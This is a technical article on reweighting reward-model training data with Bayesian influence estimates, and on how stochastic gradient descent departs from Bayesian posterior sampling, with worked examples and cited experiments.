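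| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Reweighting raised the Hard score by 14.2 points with three observables and by 10.2 with fifteen, each with a standard error of 1.2. With three observables, the Easy score fell by almost exactly as much as the Hard score rose, so the model became less biased but not a better judge overall. The fifteen-observable version gained 1.7 points overall on RM-Bench but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

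The researchers did not use the linear formula to predict the size of the effect. At the strength they chose, the formula implies that the Hard loss would fall by about 2, which is as large as the losses themselves. They accept that this is far outside the range where a linear approximation should work, so they use the formula to find a direction and treat the strength as a setting to tune. They also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

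Some weights were negative, 5.3 percent with three observables and 18.1 percent with fifteen. For these, the training program swapped the chosen and rejected answers, which teaches the model the opposite of the recorded preference. A swap isn't equivalent to the negative weight in the formula. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the swapped pair's gradient is about 7.4 times as large as the one a negative weight would produce. The inversion can also penalise good data. One large group of pairs lowered the loss on most of the observables, but the fifteen-observable target gave it less weight because it helped Easy comparisons most. This may partly explain the lower RewardBench 2 score.

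A simpler method might have worked about as well. The patterning weights correlated most strongly with the difference in length between the two answers, at only −0.23. The researchers tried reweighting by length alone, and in a single run it raised the Hard score to 72.0 but dropped Easy to 46.3 and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. That result is worse, but the length rule was far too strong, and they hadn't tuned it as they had the patterning weights. A milder version would be the natural comparison. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, gained up to 10.3 points on Hard in its main version and 13.2 when it used samples from RM-Bench. It requires no retraining, although those results come from different models.

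The most convincing part of the study may be its analysis of a failure. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right choice is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. On the Easy version of these, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent with three observables. The researchers suspected that the weights on the training pairs penalised long answers too heavily. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights. Resetting all of these weights to 1 and retraining raised accuracy to 83.0 percent, while the gain on Hard stayed at 14.6 points. Retraining therefore largely confirmed a specific claim about which data caused the behaviour. With fifteen observables,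 the problem hardly arose.

The same weights also worked on other models without new susceptibility calculations. With three observables, the Hard score rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by only 2.8, with a standard error of 1.6. The transfer between Gemma models suggests that the weights reflect something about the preference pairs and not just the region around one checkpoint. It also lets several models share the original calculation, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Where new data are available, they can raise the score far more than these weights do. A Llama-based reward model trained on tens of millions of curated pairs scores 93.5 percent on the same Hard comparisons.

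## Where gradient training departs from Bayesian updating

Patterning relies on training responding to a change in the data roughly as a posterior does. But ordinary training follows gradients from a random start for a limited number of steps, and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Depending on how the sampled weights are used, training may need to resemble Bayesian updating closely or very little.

### Whether training samples a posterior

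Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, at a constant learning rate, the weights first move towards an optimum and then keep bouncing around near it, because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. The bouncing weights have a stationary distribution, meaning one that stays the same as training continues. The paper tunes settings such as the learning rate so that this distribution approximates a posterior.

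Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and each SGD step picks one at random and moves the weight $w$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. In the long run, $w$ has mean 5 and variance $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\sigma^2 = 26/3$ is the variance of the three numbers. With a flat prior, the posterior has mean 5 and variance 1/3. A learning rate of $\alpha = 2/27$, or about 0.074, gives SGD the same mean and variance.

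But the match disappears when the data change. Without the 9, both means are 3. The posterior variance rises to 1/2 because there is less evidence, while the SGD variance falls to 0.038 because the gradients from the 2 and the 4 differ less. So even if SGD matches the posterior on one dataset, the posterior can be wrong about whether deleting a data point increases or decreases the spread of trained weights.

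With many weights, SGD usually can't match the posterior even on one dataset. In a direction where the average loss has curvature $h$ and the gradients of individual examples have variance $c$, a small learning rate $\alpha$ and batches of $m$ examples give the weights a variance of about $\alpha c/(2mh)$. The posterior variance is $1/(nh)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A single learning rate can match the two in every direction only if $c$ is the same in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states this condition and also requires the gradient noise to stay the same as the weights move. But when a model describes its data well, $c$ is close to $h$, so SGD spreads the weights about equally in steep and flat directions, while the posterior spreads them ten times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature.

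*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a form of Langevin dynamics from weaker assumptions, namely small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset and gradient noise that varies slowly with the weights. It describes the resulting equilibrium as a tempered posterior. These assumptions seem too weak to justify that description, because the noise in the previous example doesn't vary with the weights at all and the distribution still has the wrong shape.

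Networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so it may be fairer to compare functions than weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often training to zero error ends at each function, and compared this with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two correlated well for several standard networks and datasets, and the paper concludes that SGD behaves like a Bayesian optimiser "to first order". This is probably the best of the early evidence, because it concerns where training ends up, not just how the weights fluctuate around one minimum. But even if two distributions favour the same functions, one mislabelled training example could change the probabilities of those functions by different amounts in each.

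Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, extend the comparison to singular models. They observe that late in training the weights drift more slowly than ordinary random motion would carry them, and they model this as diffusion through a porous material. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much room the material leaves. With one constant set to 1, the steady state within a region is

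$$p(w) \propto \exp\big(-L(w)/D\big),$$

which is a tempered posterior with $1/D$ in the role of $n\beta$. The diffusion coefficient $D$ depends on $\lambda$, so regions with different $\lambda$ have different temperatures, and no single $\beta$ would be right for all of them.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share under SGD with its share under SGLD. The shares initially differed, but they agreed almost perfectly after a correction for $D$. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because $D$ depends on a length scale that they chose by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution. The theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

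*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Even SGLD, which is designed to sample from the posterior, would need an unrealistic number of steps to spread out over it. SGD has the further problem that its distribution isn't Bayesian at the small scales where a localised posterior operates.

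Training for longer doesn't necessarily bring gradient descent closer to the Bayesian posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on whether training time goes to infinity before or after the noise goes to zero. Without noise, gradient descent stays in the first minimum it reaches, however long it runs. A sampler with even a little noise eventually leaves a poor minimum, so if the noise is reduced to zero only after the infinite-time limit, the sampler ends in the minimum that has the most posterior probability.

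This evidence doesn't justify treating a trained network as a draw from the posterior. The leading term of the Bayesian influence function doesn't depend on that assumption. It is a damped classical influence function, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the classical function from the steps of SGD without assuming a posterior. The assumption matters for the terms the covariance adds, which depend on how widely the weights spread, and for claims about which of several solutions training will reach.

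### The order of the data

A posterior multiplies one likelihood per example, so the order of the examples doesn't change it, but order does change the result of gradient descent. In this example, a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each of the numbers 2, 4 and 9 in turn. The posterior in the last row uses a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Result with the 9 | Result without the 9 | Effect of removing it |
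|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 2, then 4, then 9 | 5.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
| Training on 9, then 4, then 2 | 3.125 | 2 | −1.125 |
| Posterior mean, any order | 3.75 | 2 | −1.75 |

The 9 has almost three times the effect when it comes last. With learning rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 instead, the weight would end at 3.75, the posterior mean, in either order. Real training schedules aren't chosen for this property, but shuffling the data and passing over them several times averages out much of the effect of an example's position.

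Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of learning in stages. A network may first learn to tell animals from plants and only later to tell birds from mammals, and an example that helps with the first distinction can interfere with the second. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses singular learning theory to predict when this will happen. In that theory, the posterior can shift abruptly from one region of weight space, or phase, to another as data accumulate. Suppose the shift is under way and the first phase still has probability $\pi$. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is then

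$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = C_{\text{within}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance inside the phases and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two phases in average loss on example $i$. The second term is largest when $\pi = 1/2$, and it disappears when one phase has all the probability.

For example, suppose the covariance inside each phase is −0.02, and the loss in the second phase is lower by 0.4 on $i$ and 0.5 on $j$. Halfway through the shift, the second term is $0.25\times0.4\times0.5 = 0.05$, so the total covariance is 0.03. More weight on example $i$ would therefore raise the loss on $j$ before and after the shift, but lower it in the middle. Influence can change sign and can peak during a transition, most sharply for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases.

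The paper tested these predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns broad categories before narrow ones, and its training is simple enough to analyse exactly. At many checkpoints, the researchers sampled nearby weights and computed Bayesian influences. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example reduced the loss on the sparrow. Later it increased that loss, most strongly as the network learned to separate mammals from birds.

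Leave-one-out retraining, measured throughout the run, showed a similar pattern. This evidence is only partly independent, because the researchers had used retraining results to choose their sampler settings. In a more convincing second experiment, they removed an example for only a short part of training, and the loss changed most when that part coincided with the peak in the example's influence.

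They found similar changes in Pythia language models, where they averaged the influences between classes of tokens. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to strengthen around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, which fits earlier findings about the induction circuit. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training and then began to interfere. They also trained a small language model with extra weight on repeated patterns. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more if they added the weight when the circuit was starting to form than if they added it earlier.

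This is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that training goes through the phases of a posterior. In the theory, the peaks come from a distribution that covers both phases. In the linear network, the sampler used $\gamma = 5{,}000$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 along a flat direction. This kept the samples close to one checkpoint, so they may never have covered both phases. An exact calculation of the influence at each stage of gradient training gave similar curves for that network without assuming a posterior. The paper names the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as its main theoretical gap.

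A localised posterior contains some information about order, because the order of the data helped determine $w^*$. But $w^*$ stays fixed while the example weights change, so the covariance can't predict what the same data would have produced in a different order. The posterior also counts all the data in the loss equally, including data the model hasn't trained on yet. At step 128 a language model has seen very little of its training text, so an influence measured there describes how the model would respond to that text at this stage, not what the text has already done.

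Unrolled differentiation follows the actual order of training, but it normally adds up an example's effects over the whole run. According to the paper, early help and later harm can then cancel. The sum is still the right quantity for predicting what deleting the example from the entire run would do, but deciding when to show an example requires knowing its effect at each stage.

### Solutions the samples don't reach

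A change of data can also make a distant solution better than the one that training found. In Bayesian terms, the relevant quantity is a region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalised posterior probability:

$$F = -\log\int_{\text{region}} p(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}\,dw \;\approx\; nL + \lambda\log n.$$

On the right, $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda$ is the region's learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

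The approximation follows from the volume rule for $\lambda$. Most of a region's probability lies on weights whose total loss is roughly $\lambda$ above the minimum, so their average loss is roughly $\lambda/n$ above its minimum. As $n$ grows, the volume of those weights shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, and their likelihood is about $e^{-nL}$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $n$. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives $nL + \lambda\log n$, plus terms that grow more slowly with $n$, which the example below leaves out. The Bayesian information criterion, an older rule for choosing between models, has $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. It can distinguish two solutions of the same network only by their loss, because both have the same $d$.

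Suppose a network trained on 100,000 examples has two possible solutions. Solution A fits better, with an average loss of 0.100, but is more complex, with $\lambda = 20$. Solution B has an average loss of 0.102 and $\lambda = 10$.

| Solution | $nL$ | $\lambda\log n$ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original data | 10,000 | 230.3 | 10,230.3 |
| B, original data | 10,200 | 115.1 | 10,315.1 |
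| A, after its loss rises by 0.001 | 10,100 | 230.3 | 10,330.3 |

On the original data, A has the lower free energy by about 85 nats, which makes it about $10^{37}$ times as probable as B (each nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.718). If 1,000 of the examples are replaced with others on which A's loss is 0.1 higher, and B's average loss stays the same, then A's average loss rises by only 0.001. But B is now favoured by about 15 nats, or nearly four million to one.

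Sampling around A would correctly predict that the loss there rises slightly, but it would not show that the posterior as a whole has moved to B. Removing the penalty and sampling the full posterior on the original data would not help either, because B's probability is so small that no practical number of draws would include it. The covariance would also be practically zero. B's probability rises from 1 to 99 percent while A's loss increases from 0.00080 to 0.00090 above its original value, and the slope at the starting point does not reflect this rise.

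Tempering with a high temperature makes sampling easier, but it can also change which solution has more probability. With the inverse temperature $\beta$, the free energy becomes approximately $n\beta L + \lambda\log(n\beta)$. At $n\beta = 200$, the value that Kreer and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, solution B would already have the lower free energy on the original data, by about 53 nats, if the approximation holds at such a high temperature.

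Retraining may not follow the posterior from A to B. Training takes a path from a random start rather than comparing free energies across weight space, so it may reach A again because early learning still leads there. In Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiment, some networks learned to check nesting and others learned to count, although all had the same training data. A posterior at $\beta = 1$ would put nearly all its probability on one rule unless the two rules' free energies were within a few nats of each other. Adding "almost equal" sequences then shifted the mixture moderately toward nesting rather than switching every network to it. The direction of the shift agreed with the theory, but the size of a free-energy difference is probably a poor guide to how many training runs will change their solution.

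Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that researchers should focus on local sampling, because nobody can guarantee that a sampler covers the full posterior of a large network. Local samples can still help with distant solutions if someone has already found them. With one checkpoint near A and another near B, a researcher could estimate $L$ and $\lambda$ at each, calculate the free energies under the old and new data, and predict which solution has more posterior probability. The estimates would have to be accurate, because overestimating A's $\lambda$ by 10 percent raises its estimated free energy by 23 nats, more than the 15 nats that separate the solutions after the change. The method also can't find a solution that no training run has visited, and a classifier trained without the night photographs may be such a solution.

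### A small adjustment or a new training run

The classical influence function is local too. It approximates the proximal Bregman response, a small adjustment to the trained model, better than it approximates retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues divided its mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three arise because the proximal Bregman response starts from the trained weights, penalises movement away from them, and treats a model that has not converged as if it had. The other two are errors in approximating that response, which come from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse of the curvature matrix.

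In neural networks, the three changes to the question accounted for most of the mismatch. The table below gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
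| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so a single correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. The ordinary correlation of −0.55 between influence and retraining for the perceptron probably came from a few extreme examples, since the rank correlation is 0.01. But the last column is clearly the strongest in most rows, which supports their claim that influence functions are accurate about a different question.

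Much of this carries over to the localised posterior, which also starts from the finished weights and discourages movement away from them with a Gaussian penalty. Bae and colleagues note that such a penalty resembles early stopping, so the damped response approximates the effect of a limited number of gradient descent steps from the trained model. In a flat direction, damping of strength $\lambda_d$ on the average loss gives the same response as $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$ when $\alpha T = 1/\lambda_d$. The CIFAR-10 settings of Kreer and colleagues imply damping of 50, which corresponds to two steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so they roughly describe a very brief continuation of training.

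The proximal Bregman objective and the localised posterior handle unfinished training differently. The first replaces the training loss with a measure of how much predictions have changed, so the trained model is optimal by construction. The second keeps the training loss, and if that loss still has a slope at $w^*$, the sampled weights shift downhill. For a quadratic loss, this shift doesn't affect the influence on the weights themselves, because the slope moves the centre of the distribution without changing its covariance matrix. The effect of the extra training, which Bae and colleagues call a nuisance, therefore largely cancels for the localised posterior too.

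Negative curvature is more of a problem. The localised posterior includes it, unlike the Gauss–Newton matrix in the classical formula. At the CIFAR-10 settings, the penalty is too weak to hold the weights near $w^*$ in any direction where the average loss has curvature below −50. Trained networks seldom seem to have curvature this negative, but early checkpoints might.

Sampling also changes the remaining two errors. The distribution accounts for departures from a quadratic loss, which the classical formula ignores, and random sampling error replaces the error of the approximate inverse. This doesn't show that the Bayesian version predicts the proximal response more accurately. One could test that directly by optimising the proximal Bregman objective for a set of deletions and comparing the results with the classical and Bayesian influence estimates. The test would take much less computation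 than retraining from scratch, and would distinguish sampling errors from differences in what is being estimated.

The local answer is the useful one when someone cares about the model already trained. A person who suspects the van's label needs to know whether it is distorting the current classifier, not what every retrained classifier would do. The same applies to a developer who plans to fine-tune a model briefly or to reduce the effect of certain data through further training. A local estimate is weaker support for claiming that the model could never have learned some behaviour without a particular source, because the model might have learned it from another source.

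Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well local scores identify where a behaviour came from. They removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction, or were linked to a particular fact, from the training text of small language models, then trained new models on the rest. If only the original model preferred the correct test sentence, the removed text had been necessary. They then checked whether three classical influence methods ranked that text highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, and the share that did varied with the behaviour, model size and method. These results are encouraging for finding related data but too inconsistent to establish where a behaviour came from.

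### Repeating the continuation of training

If the localised posterior describes a brief continuation of training, its predictions should be compared with real continuations, which also vary between repetitions. Truong (2026) measured that variation for a different kind of change in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong counts two checkpoints as equivalent if they respond alike when training continues under a given intervention for a given number of steps.

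The networks were one-layer transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs and continued training from each one three times. Each continuation had two branches trained on identical batches. In one branch, he tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for the first 200 steps. He measured the response as the difference in log test loss between the two branches.

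He then compared two variances: $\sigma_c^2$, the variance of the response between checkpoints, and $\sigma_r^2$, the variance between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. His measure of reproducibility is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_r^2}.$$

After 500 steps, the share of variation due to differences between checkpoints was $0.1334/(0.1334+0.00945) = 0.934$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.894 to 0.967. This share fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The differences between checkpoints kept growing, but those between repetitions grew much faster.

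These figures limit how well any method could predict the response from the checkpoint alone. If we set aside the differences between whole runs, as Truong does, even a perfect prediction of each checkpoint's average response would correlate with the result of a single continuation at $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.97 after 500 steps and 0.73 after 2,000. A local prediction might therefore look much worse at the longer horizon even if it predicted the average exactly.

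Truong also tested whether a checkpoint's present state can predict its response. He computed 15 descriptors, including statistics of the weights, the internal representations and the gradients. Within a run, they helped to predict how a checkpoint's response would deviate from the run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46. He then used them to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. They appeared to improve the matches by 16.1 percent over weight norm and loss alone, but 30 percent of placebo tests, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well. So a descriptor can help to predict a network's future response without reliably identifying which networks will respond alike. Similar susceptibilities may likewise be an unreliable sign that two models will respond alike.

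His criticism of susceptibilities is that they measure response as a posterior average, which involves no independent continuations of training. Researchers can repeat the sampling, but differences between chains measure the sampler's error, not how much the outcome of training varies. This doesn't make the covariance formula wrong, because a posterior average is a definite number whether or not training is reproducible. But a precise estimate of the covariance doesn't show whether training would respond the same way twice.

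Truong's evidence comes from one small task and one type of intervention, and he cautions that the high reproducibility may depend on the unusually structured way networks learn modular addition. He changed only the optimiser's settings, but the design would transfer easily to changes in the data. Someone could give a group of training examples more weight for 200 steps, continue each checkpoint several times with and without the extra weight, and compare the average response with the sampled covariance. The number of steps at which the two stop agreeing would directly measure how far ahead the local answer remains useful.
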